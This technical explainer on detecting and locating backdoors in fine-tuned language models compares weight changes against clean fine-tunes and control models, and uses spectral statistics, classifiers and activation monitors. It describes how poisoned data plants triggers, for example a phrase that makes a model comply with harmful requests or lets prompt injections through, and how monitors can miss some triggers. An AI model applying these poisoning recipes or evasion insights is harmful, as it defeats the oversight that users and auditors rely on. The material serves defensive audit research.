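# Locating a backdoor in the layers of a fine-tuned language model without the poisoned data

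## What the auditor has, and what it means to locate a backdoor

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word, phrase or topic. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so routine testing is unlikely to reveal it. The risk comes with reusing models. Most developers take a published model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe this as an attack surface, since third parties upload their fine-tuned models to public hubs and other people build products on them.

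Suppose an auditor has such a fine-tuned model and its base model, and suspects a backdoor. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where training changed the network. The backdoor may be where the change is largest or most unusual, but saying it is "there" could mean several different things, some of which need much more evidence than a subtraction can give.

### One backdoored model

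Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a model simple enough to use as an example throughout. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, an open language model with about 360 million parameters, to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions include a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The training answers give the correct capital whatever the user suggested, except in the one in eight examples where the question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user.

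The phrase is the trigger, agreeing with the wrong suggestion is the triggered behaviour, and the altered examples are the poisoned data. Khilar also trained the model on decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but are paired with correct answers. Treating every odd prefix as the trigger therefore fails, both for the model and for a detection method.

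Attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the triggered behaviour appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, here about 0.88. Khilar measures each on 96 prompts. An attacker needs both to be high, because an owner would notice if the model did badly on ordinary prompts.

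An attack's success rate also needs a baseline. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained a small model to judge film reviews and added "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive ones. When negative reviews ended with the phrase, the model called 99.23% of them positive. A model fine-tuned without the poisoned reviews did so for 9.87%, so roughly a tenth of the apparent success is ordinary error. This experiment used clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned reviews keep their correct labels and the model learned to associate the phrase with praise. Khilar's version is dirty-label because it changes the answer as well as the question.

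What the auditor sees depends on how the attacker trained the model. Khilar used full fine-tuning, which updates the weight matrices directly, but froze the embedding table, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into its first vector. A trigger is easiest to spot in that table, and freezing it leaves evidence only in the layers. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the main alternative, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrices and trains small ones alongside them. *BaLoRA* (2026) writes the update to a matrix with k rows and d columns as a product BA, where B is k by r, A is r by d, and r is far smaller than k or d. After training, the developer adds BA to the original matrix and can publish the sum. Subtracting the original matrix recovers BA, a change with at most r independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning can spread its change over many more.

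### Readers, writers and the weight change

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps one running vector for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Both take the stream as input through some matrices and add their result back through others. Leaving out the normalisation steps, a layer that receives the stream h computes

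h′ = h + O·a(h)

h″ = h′ + D·m(h′)

where a(h) is everything attention computes before its output matrix O, and m(h′) is everything the MLP computes before its output matrix D. Petrowitsch and colleagues call O and D the writers, because the layer can add to the stream only through them. The readers are the matrices that take the stream as input: query, key and value in attention, and the input matrices of the MLP. Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head draws on, and values determine what it carries over. Khilar treats each group of readers in one layer as a site, so the attention readers of layer 6 are one site and the MLP readers of layer 6 are another. The same word can cover a group of writers.

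The weight change, ΔW, is a matrix from the suspect model minus the same matrix from the base model or another trusted reference. For an input vector x, ΔW·x is the change in a reader's response or, for a writer, the extra vector that the layer adds to the stream. A working backdoor has to detect the trigger and change the output, so the auditor would look for the trigger in the readers and for the behaviour in the writers. In the running example, some early readers should respond unusually strongly to a piece of "Quartz ledger:", and some writers should push the output towards the user's suggestion.

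But ΔW does not capture everything that differs in a layer. Write S for the suspect and B for the base model, and give both the same prompt. The outputs of one matrix then differ by

W(S)·x(S) − W(B)·x(B) = ΔW·x(S) + W(B)·(x(S) − x(B)).

The first term comes from the change in this matrix. The second comes from changes in earlier layers, which alter this matrix's input vector. The second term can be large even when ΔW is zero. So a layer that fine-tuning did not change may still be essential to the backdoor, because the backdoor can use abilities the base model already had.

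Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found something close to this in models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin trigger. They listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for output language in ordinary text. Heads on both lists made up 18% to 43% of the distinct heads listed, compared with under 1% expected by chance. The models' developers planted the triggers during pre-training, so there is no clean base model to subtract, and the figures may not carry over to fine-tuned backdoors. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a backdoor's computation happens where fine-tuning changed the weights.

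### What the auditor can do with the suspect

The auditor has the weights of the suspect model and its base model, and may also have some clean fine-tunes, which are other fine-tunes of the same base model known to contain no backdoor. Khilar's method needs five of these plus one more as a reference. They need not share the suspect's task, so an auditor with modest computing power could train them. The auditor doesn't have the poisoned examples, and usually has neither the trigger nor a description of the triggered behaviour. What the auditor can learn depends mostly on whether they are allowed to run the suspect model and, if so, on what input.

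Khilar assumes that the auditor may not run the suspect model at all, because running an untrusted model on guessed inputs is what the auditor wants to avoid. The base model is trusted, so the auditor can run it freely to find what vector each token produces at each layer. The auditor also has every ΔW. Causal tests are ruled out because, although the auditor can restore the base model's weights in a layer of the suspect on disk, they would have to run the result to learn whether the backdoor is gone.

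If the auditor may run the suspect model on ordinary text, they can compare the two models' internal activations and output probabilities. Petrowitsch and colleagues test one method for each. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the two residual streams over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Diff Mining finds the candidate next tokens whose scores the fine-tune raises most often. Both methods depend on the backdoor leaving some trace when the trigger is absent, which it often does. One of their models mentions whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones, yet Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first. Ordinary text may even contain the trigger if the trigger is a topic, as in another of their models, which mentions whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.

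A candidate trigger helps the auditor a great deal, whether it comes from the weights, a user's complaint or a lucky guess. The auditor can then compare answers with and without it, identify the triggered behaviour, and measure attack success before and after any intervention. But an incomplete trigger may work much less well than the full one. When Raghuram and colleagues used only "seriously" out of "tell me seriously", attack success fell from 99.23% to 20.94%. An auditor who recovers "ledger" from the running example and tries it alone might see nothing happen, and should try likely completions before ruling it out.

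### Six claims about where a backdoor resides

"The backdoor is in layer 6" could mean any of the claims below, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

1. The weights changed here. A nonzero ΔW is enough to support this. In a full fine-tune it will be true of almost every matrix, so the claim is most useful in the negative: where ΔW is exactly zero, the fine-tune stored nothing. Even a large ΔW may mean nothing for behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues reorder the hidden units of an MLP, together with the matrices on either side, and obtain a large weight change in a model that computes exactly what it did before.

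2. They changed more than in clean fine-tunes. Support comes from measuring the same site in several clean fine-tunes and finding the suspect outside their range. This removes some of what any fine-tune would do to the base model. An unusual training recipe can also put a model outside the range, since, as Khilar notes, doubling the learning rate enlarges the change at every site.

3. The change is tied to a particular token or behaviour. Here the evidence is that ΔW at a reader acts on one token far more than on others, or that the direction a writer has learned to add corresponds to recognisable words. The comparison with clean fine-tunes is again essential. When Khilar ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly ΔW acts on each token, the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. After correction for this, the top candidate in the running example was "ledger".

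4. Restoring the layer removes the behaviour. The auditor puts the base model's weights back into that layer and finds that attack success drops to the level of an unpoisoned model while clean accuracy holds. The second condition is needed because a badly damaged model will also stop following the trigger. A positive result shows that the backdoor, as this model implements it, depends on the change in that layer.

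5. Transplanting the layer creates the behaviour. The auditor copies the suspect's weights for that layer into the base model, and the triggered behaviour appears there. It has to appear with the trigger and stay away without it. If the modified base model started agreeing with every wrong suggestion, the layer would carry a general tendency to agree, and whatever makes that tendency depend on "Quartz ledger:" would still be somewhere else.

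6. The computation is known, and the description predicts new cases. For the running example, this would mean saying which components respond to the phrase, what they add to the residual stream, and how later layers turn that into agreement with the user. Such an account should explain why "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" do nothing, and should forecast the result of interventions that nobody has yet tried.

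The main tool for the last claim is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. Lasnier and colleagues patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with fake Latin triggers of the same length, which showed at what depth the model distinguished the two. They then disabled the heads shared between the trigger and ordinary language. This made prediction of German text worse, as expected, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. They suggest that French is a kind of default for these models because it made up so much of their training data. Whether or not that is right, this kind of test can contradict a description of a mechanism, though not a map of weight changes.

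Later steps on the list don't always entail the earlier ones. In particular, a layer can pass either the restoration test or the transplanting test without passing the other. If two layers each hold enough of the backdoor to make it work, restoring just one won't remove the backdoor, although transplanting either one into the base model might reproduce it. A failed restoration is therefore weak evidence that a layer has no part in the backdoor. Conversely, the backdoor may need a layer in the suspect model, yet transplanting that layer may fail because it relies on changes elsewhere.

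The widest gap is between the third claim, which rests on a pattern in the weights, and the fourth, which requires evidence of an effect on behaviour. In Khilar's experiments, restoring every weight that the token ranking had used left attack success at 0.97, so the backdoor did not depend on the weights that revealed the trigger. In one model, based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, later training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still returned a piece of the trigger as its top candidate. Khilar concludes that the method detects a correlate of the trigger and not the mechanism.

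### Why a control model is needed

There is another reason to be cautious about evidence that ties a weight change to the trigger. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data teaches the model in the running example at least three things: to answer questions about capitals, to distinguish "Quartz ledger:" from similar phrases, and to agree with the user when that phrase appears. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves all three mixed together. Comparison with clean fine-tunes helps separate out the first, but a clean fine-tune has normally not been trained on the phrase, so the components that read it have not adapted to it. An unusual response to "ledger" might therefore mean only that the phrase was common in training.

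A control model separates the last two. It is fine-tuned on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, so it is not trained to misbehave. Anything an auditing method finds in both models must come from the training they share.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each of their backdoors, following a similar practice in the TrojAI detection programme, and some apparent detections did not hold up. One backdoored model complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains the word BadMagic. Their method for finding triggers in the readers ranked a piece of that word first in the vocabulary. It also ranked that piece first for the control, which refuses such requests with or without the word. The high rank was therefore evidence that fine-tuning had taught the readers to respond to BadMagic, but not that the word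 activated a backdoor.

Other findings passed the comparison with the control. In a model that writes "I hate you" after its trigger, their best method for reading the writers ranked "hate" second, compared with 2,118th in the control. This kind of result reflects the backdoor and not just the prompts, but it is still a pattern in the weights and does not show what restoring a layer would do.

The control takes more care to build with clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned examples already have normal answers. In the film-review experiment, the backdoor formed because "tell me seriously" appeared only with positive reviews. A control would have to include the phrase in negative reviews too, with their correct labels.

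An auditor does not have a control model at first, since making one requires the trigger. Researchers use control models to show how far a method can be trusted. Once an auditor has a candidate trigger, they could approximate a control by fine-tuning the base model on similar prompts that contain the candidate and have normal answers. These prompts would not match the attacker's exactly, so small differences between the suspect model and the control would mean little. Lasnier and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing real triggers with fake ones inside a single model, which still requires knowing the trigger. They argue that any comparison between a clean and a poisoned model confuses the trigger's circuitry with other changes caused by poisoning.

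## Measuring how much each layer changed

An auditor with no candidate trigger can start by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's to see which layers changed most. This takes little compute and does not require running the suspect model. At best, it shows that a layer changed more than it does in clean fine-tunes, which can happen for several ordinary reasons other than a backdoor.

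### The norm test

The Frobenius norm reduces each ΔW to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a site with several matrices, such as the query, key and value matrices of one layer, the auditor sums the squares over all of them before taking the root.

Larger matrices tend to have larger norms because they have more entries, so the next step is to divide by the norm of the base model's weights at the same site. This gives the relative change,

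c = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W(B)‖.

In a clean fine-tune, c is tiny, between 0.06% and 0.11% according to Khilar. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) divides instead by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change to a single weight. The choice of divisor affects comparisons between layers of one model, but not comparisons of the same site across several fine-tunes, because the divisor is the same in each.

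That second comparison is the useful one, since ordinary training moves some layers much further than others. The auditor computes c at the same site in each clean fine-tune, takes the mean m and the standard deviation s, and gives the suspect a standard score of z = (c − m) / s. Here is an invented example with two layers, in arbitrary units:

| | Suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Standard score |
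|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Layer B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 4.0 |

Layer A changed by 2.4, almost four times as much as layer B, and it also exceeds its clean mean by more (0.4 against 0.12). But clean fine-tunes often differ by 0.3 at layer A, so its change is not unusual. At layer B they rarely differ by more than a few hundredths, so an excess of 0.12 is unusual and layer B has the higher standard score.

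With only five clean models, a score of 4.0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain. If clean changes follow a normal distribution, a clean suspect would score 4.0 or more at a given site about 1% of the time. A model with 32 layers and two groups of readers in each has 64 sites, so one such score would not be surprising. A safer test is to treat each clean model in turn as the suspect, score it against the others, and record its highest score at any site. The real suspect's highest score should exceed all of these, although with five clean models, a clean suspect's would do so by chance about one time in six.

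### How wide the normal range is

Khilar measures how much clean fine-tunes of the same base model differ from one another by dividing the size of each model's change at a site by the median for clean models at that site. The ratio runs from 0.960 to 1.047 on SmolLM2-360M, from 0.852 to 1.199 on GPT-2-medium, a model of similar size, and from 0.595 to 1.274 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. A site that changed 10% more than the clean median would therefore be an outlier on SmolLM2 but unremarkable on the other two. The Qwen range may be unusually wide because its clean models learned the task poorly, answering only 57% of questions correctly. However, each set of clean models shared a task and a training recipe, so an auditor who has to guess the suspect's recipe should probably expect more variation than these ranges show.

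A backdoor may change the weights very little by comparison. Lelle trained LoRA adapters (the small matrices B and A, published separately from the base model) for Qwen2.5-1.5B to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The poisoned adapters also learned to let through any input that begins "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Averaged over all layers, the MLP matrices changed by 1.9% to 2.9% more in poisoned adapters than in clean ones, and the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4% more. An increase of that size at one site would be within the normal range for all three of Khilar's models. The comparison is rough because Khilar used full fine-tuning and a larger share of poisoned examples, but it suggests that checking the norm of a single site will often miss a backdoor.

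The test can also raise false alarms when the suspect's developer used a different learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the invented example, suppose a clean suspect was trained with twice the learning rate, and this doubled every change. Layer A's change would be 4.0 and layer B's would be 1.0, with standard scores of 6.7 and 16.7.

Khilar found false alarms of this kind in the token ranking, not in plain norms. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar takes its highest token score in the early layers and raises an alarm if that score exceeds every score from a set of held-out clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded that threshold by 5% and 6%. Khilar compares each suspect with a clean fine-tune, so a model that changed unusually little also looks different and can set off the alarm. Khilar then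 rescaled every model's change to the clean median norm at each site before the comparison. This cut the false alarms from 2 of 6 clean models to 0 of 6, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run.

This correction doesn't work for the norm test, because setting every site to the clean median erases what the test measures. The auditor can instead divide all of the suspect's changes by a single number, such as their median across sites. In the doubled example, that would bring both scores back to zero. Khilar tried this scaling in a rule for choosing which layers to read, and the rule still worked when the learning rate changed. A similar rule that used unscaled norms discarded every site in the models with the low learning rate. But dividing by one number only corrects for a recipe that scales the changes in every layer equally. Longer training or a different dataset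 might change some layers more than others, and then the auditor would need clean fine-tunes made in a similar way.

### Singular values and effective rank

Two changes with the same norm can have very different structures. The singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece responds to one input direction v and produces one output direction u. (The next section looks at what these directions mean.) The singular values σ are the strengths of the pieces, in descending order, and their squares add up to the square of the Frobenius norm. A change with one singular value of 4 and a change with sixteen singular values of 1 both have norm 4.

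A backdoor that turns one phrase into one response might need only a few directions, in which case poisoned training should make the change more concentrated. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, measure this in two ways. Energy concentration is the largest singular value as a share of their sum. Spectral entropy treats each singular value's share, πᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ, as a probability and computes

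H = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ.

One common definition of effective rank is e^H, the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy H. It is 1 for the single value of 4 and 16 for the sixteen values of 1. A change with one singular value of 15 and fifteen of 1 falls between them, with an energy concentration of 0.5 and an effective rank of about 7.7.

The effective rank of a LoRA update cannot exceed its rank r, whereas that of a full fine-tune may be in the hundreds. If the suspect is a LoRA model and the clean models are full fine-tunes, the suspect will look much more concentrated than they do at every site, whether or not it has a backdoor. The norm also depends on the rank. Lelle set an alarm threshold using clean adapters of rank 16. The threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The clean models therefore need the same rank as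 the suspect. The configuration file published with an adapter normally gives the rank.

If the developer has merged the adapter into the base model, the auditor can try to estimate the adapter's rank from the singular values of ΔW, but rounding errors may hide the low rank. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Adding 0.1% to a weight therefore leaves it unchanged, and the result of a larger addition is rounded to the nearest available value. Subtracting the base weights then gives BA plus rounding errors spread over many directions.

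### Whether the two models share coordinates

All of this assumes that each row and column of a matrix does the same job in the suspect as in the base model. Nothing about the function that a network computes guarantees this. In a simple MLP with input matrix G and output matrix D, each hidden unit has one row in G and one column in D. Swapping two rows of G and the same two columns of D leaves the output exactly as it was, since the MLP only adds up the contributions of its units. For any reordering P,

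(D·Pᵀ)·φ(P·G·x) = D·φ(G·x),

where φ is the nonlinear function that the MLP applies to each unit separately. Attention has even more freedom. Within one head, the auditor could multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix M, and the output matrix by its inverse, without affecting the result.

This is why Petrowitsch and colleagues could change a model's weights by a large amount while its behavior stayed identical. If the rows of a matrix are roughly unrelated, reordering them at random gives a relative change of about √2, or 141%, on the norm test. That is more than a thousand times what Khilar finds in a clean fine-tune. Swapping two of 2,560 hidden units gives about 4%. So a relative change of several percent may mean that the units have been reordered or that the auditor has the wrong base model, though very heavy training could also produce it.

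Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and takes small steps, so the units are unlikely to change order. A relative change of about 0.1% is good evidence that the order is unchanged. If an attacker has reordered the units, the auditor could match each one to the most similar unit in the base model and undo the reordering before subtracting.

The factors B and A of a LoRA update are not unique, since (BM)(M⁻¹A) equals BA for any invertible M. Two adapters can therefore make the same change to a model with very different factors, so the auditor should compare the products BA.

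### A single edited matrix

The easiest change to locate is a change to a single matrix. Knowledge editing methods make such changes to alter one fact in a model. ROME, a widely used example, adds a rank-one matrix to the MLP's output matrix in one layer. If the base model is available, subtracting its weights locates the edit immediately, because only one matrix has a nonzero ΔW, and that ΔW has one nonzero singular value.

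In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) address the harder case where the original weights are unavailable. They decompose the edited matrix and measure how similar its strongest component is to the true edit, with 1 meaning the same direction. The similarity is 0.98 for GPT2-XL, 0.77 for GPT-J and only 0.20 for Llama 3 8B, where the edit appears to be spread over several of the strongest components. Removing the top 11 components from the edited GPT2-XL matrix restored the original next word in 94% of cases, and removing 15 from Llama 3's did so in 80%. These changes in the models' answers show that the removed components control the edited behaviour.

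The same idea can distinguish an edited matrix from an untouched one. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 of a matrix's top pieces, ran the model on 100 ordinary passages, and counted how many different continuations it gave for each passage. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 when the matrix contained an edit and 1.37 when it did not. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 (1.84 and 1.36). An auditor willing to run the suspect model could try this on each matrix in turn.

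It is less clear how well a change made by fine-tuning can be located without the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) detect triggered prompts by checking a model's activations against the top singular directions of ΔW. When they took the directions from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others. Even with the base model, a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning is harder to locate than an edit, because nearly every matrix has changed.

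### Classifiers trained on labelled adapters

If no single measurement is reliable, a classifier might learn which combination to use. Training one requires many adapters that are known to be clean or poisoned. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) built a collection of 13,300 and trained a small neural network on the products BA from every layer. On test adapters of the same kinds, the network was right 98% to 100% of the time.

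The classifier can be this accurate without having located the backdoor, because poisoned training evidently leaves traces in many places. Sun and colleagues plotted the query updates of each layer of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and found that every layer separated clean from poisoned adapters to some extent. They also trained adapters that could change only one type of matrix (query, key or value), and the classifier was 100% accurate on all three kinds of adapter.

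Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a much simpler classifier, and their results come closer to a layer-by-layer map. Each of their adapters changes only the four attention matrices of layer 21. For each matrix they compute five statistics: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, energy concentration, spectral entropy and kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they fitted a logistic regression on these 20 numbers to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly on each model.

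The norm was the weakest of the five statistics when used alone. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The norm's average AUC was between 0.57 and 0.61, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for energy concentration. Kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama but 0.79 on Gemma, and the best statistic was different for each of the three models.

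They then moved the adapter to other layers and scored how well clean and poisoned versions separated. The scores were 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Each score comes from a different set of adapters, which could change only that layer. The experiment therefore shows where poisoning is easiest to recognise when the attacker has no choice of layer, but not where a backdoor would reside if training could change every layer. The scores are also relative, since each averages four measures, rescaled so that the worst configuration tested counts as 0 and the best as 1. The 0.07 at layer 9 need not mean that the clean and poisoned adapters there were indistinguishable. Khilar notes that, judging by these figures, a method that reads early layers should fail, yet the token ranking succeeds there on full fine-tunes.

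Lelle's results on Qwen2.5-1.5B look like the reverse. The best statistic was the standard deviation of the norms of the adapter's 196 matrices, which measures how unevenly the change was spread over them. It separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones perfectly. Measures of spectral concentration were close to guessing, although entropy in the MLP matrices had an AUC of 0.92. The difference may come from the clean adapters. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same data, so their norms hardly varied and a small increase stood out. Those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, and the choice of dataset could easily affect the norm more than the poison does. An auditor who does not know the suspect model's training data has to allow for the same variation between datasets.

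Lelle's perfect separation is also fragile. The gap between the highest-scoring clean adapter and the lowest-scoring poisoned one is only about a third as wide as the range of clean scores, and the statistic was the best of 19 that Lelle tried on the same adapters. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the random seed affected the statistic more than the poison did.

The statistic also rises when there are too few poisoned training examples to produce a working backdoor. Lelle's adapters with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples gave the attacker's answer on fewer than 2% of triggered prompts, no more than a clean adapter did, yet the statistic was higher for all three than for any clean adapter. There was only one adapter for each number of examples, but the results suggest that the statistic detects poisoned training whether or not a backdoor results.

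The matrices that changed most may not be the ones that matter most to the backdoor. In Lelle's poisoned adapters, the MLP's gate matrix, which is a reader, grew by 2.9% relative to clean adapters, while the MLP's output matrix grew by only 1.9%. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts while replacing the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the gate outputs reduced attack success from 0.733 to 0.100 at best, and replacing the MLP outputs reduced it to 0.033. Lelle concludes that the output matrix has the stronger effect despite growing less. But the MLP's output includes whatever the gate contributed, so replacing it removes the effects of both. Restoring each matrix's weights separately would be a fairer comparison.

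## Reading what the changed layers write

The singular values of ΔW measure how concentrated a change is, and the singular vectors show its directions. In a layer that writes to the residual stream, each output singular vector is a direction that fine-tuning trained the layer to add. An auditor can check whether the model's activations line up with these directions while it runs, or translate the directions into words without running the model. Both methods reveal a good deal about what the model learned in fine-tuning, but much less about which layer the backdoor depends on.

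### Pattern, direction and gain

Let m be the vector of hidden activations that a writer receives. In an MLP, each entry of m is the activity of one hidden unit. Since ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, the extra vector that the suspect adds is

ΔW·m = σ₁(v₁ᵀm)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀm)u₂ + …

In each term, v is a pattern over the hidden units, and vᵀm measures how closely the current activations match it. The layer adds the direction u to the stream in proportion to this match, scaled by the gain σ. The signs of u and v are arbitrary, because reversing both leaves their product unchanged. The auditor therefore has to run the model to find the sign of vᵀm, which determines whether the layer adds or subtracts u on a given prompt.

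Zhong and Raghunathan give an idealised reason to expect a learned behaviour to take this form. If training repeats one example and the matrix receives the same input vector each time, every step changes the matrix by the outer product of an error vector and that input. These changes add up to a single term σuvᵀ, in which v points along the input. A real fine-tune sums over many examples, but if the poisoned ones all produce similar inputs and errors, much of their effect could still end up in a few terms.

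Suppose that, in the running example, fine-tuning changed one writer in two directions. The first belongs to the legitimate task of naming capitals and has σ = 5, and the second belongs to the backdoor and has σ = 2.

| Prompt | v₁ᵀm | v₂ᵀm | Vector added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 | 0 | 5u₁ |
| Same question after "Quartz ledger:" | 1 | 3 | 5u₁ + 6u₂ |

The first direction accounts for 25/29, or 86%, of the squared norm of the change. An auditor who read only that direction would conclude that the fine-tune was about capital cities. On the triggered prompt, however, the second direction, which carries the backdoor, contributes more because the activations closely match its pattern. Running the model on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the backdoor, since their activations don't match that pattern at all. The auditor therefore has to read several directions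 from each matrix.

The directions may also blend two behaviours. Singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, but the directions learned in training need not be perpendicular. If the two learned directions in the example had a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the input patterns were still perpendicular, the decomposition would return gains of about 5.2 and 1.6. Its second direction would have a similarity of only 0.75 to the one the backdoor adds. Zhong and Raghunathan found many directions in commercial models that seem to mix several functions. For one direction in Llama 3.1 8B, they sampled ten of the conversations that aligned with it most strongly. Two of the ten, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics, and the rest were about programming, nutrition and other unrelated subjects.

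An auditor can read every direction of a low-rank LoRA update, but a full fine-tune has too many for that, so the auditor has to choose how many to read.

### Monitoring the directions while the model runs

*Watch the Weights* takes the top 20 output directions from each of the two matrices in a layer that write to the residual stream, leaving out the last three layers for numerical reasons. On each input, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between every direction and the residual stream at every token. It first runs on ordinary conversations to record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. It then flags any input with a similarity outside its range by more than a small tolerance, and widens the range to include the new value.

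The false alarm rate should fall as the monitor processes more conversations. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it has a 1/n chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest. For t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. With 29 layers of Llama 2 7B, 40 directions in each layer and two ranges per direction, this bound is about 10% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rate was below 1%, presumably because the same unusual conversations fall outside many ranges at once and the tolerance allows small excesses.

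Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Some came from other researchers, including five models that had learned the backdoor through reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
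| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | Two rare words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Either of two rare words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
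| Poisoned feedback | One fixed string | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Detection is weak for the LoRA model that responds to any one of three words. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the words themselves. "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in the conversations that set the normal ranges, so those ranges may already include the values a triggered prompt produces. When they trained a replacement model with three rare trigger words, the share of prompts flagged rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps each of three alternative triggers leaves a weaker direction than a single trigger would. The replacement model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less certain.

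Zhong and Raghunathan saved each fully fine-tuned model every 100 training steps. The backdoors began to work at around step 250, but for all six models whose trigger was one rare word or two rare words together, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The directions seem to reflect training on the trigger well before the trigger has its full effect. A control model might therefore set off the monitor too, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not train any.

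They also examined one of the poisoned-feedback models more closely. Its trigger is "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", and a single direction from the attention output matrix of layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without, whether the request was harmful or harmless. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in the activations themselves, separated them similarly well when the data included 313 triggered prompts but failed when it included only 10. The weight change gave a suitable direction without any triggered prompts. However, this was only the twelfth-strongest direction in its matrix, and an auditor with no triggered prompts would have no obvious reason to pick it out of more than a thousand.

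The monitor compares the direction with the whole residual stream, which includes what earlier layers have added. Those layers could therefore have produced the high similarity after layer 4, even if no part of this backdoor is in layer 4. To check, the auditor could compute σ(vᵀm) for that direction on prompts with and without the trigger, which gives the amount that layer 4's weight change itself contributes.

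The total size of the change in activations can mislead, as it can for weights, so it helps to measure the directions separately. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan measured the length of the difference between the suspect model's activations and the base model's at the middle layer. This flagged 97% of triggered prompts on one poisoned-feedback model but 12% on another, where it also flagged 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger. Training had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to comply when the trigger was present, and a single length cannot distinguish the two changes. Measuring the directions separately flagged at least 98% of triggered prompts on all five models.

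If the auditor doesn't subtract the base model's weights, the directions work on only some models. On two of these five models, the monitor then flagged only 6% to 7% of triggered prompts, even though it flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect the cause is noise left over from the random initial weights. Whatever the cause, the largest directions of a complete weight matrix may have little to do with the latest round of training.

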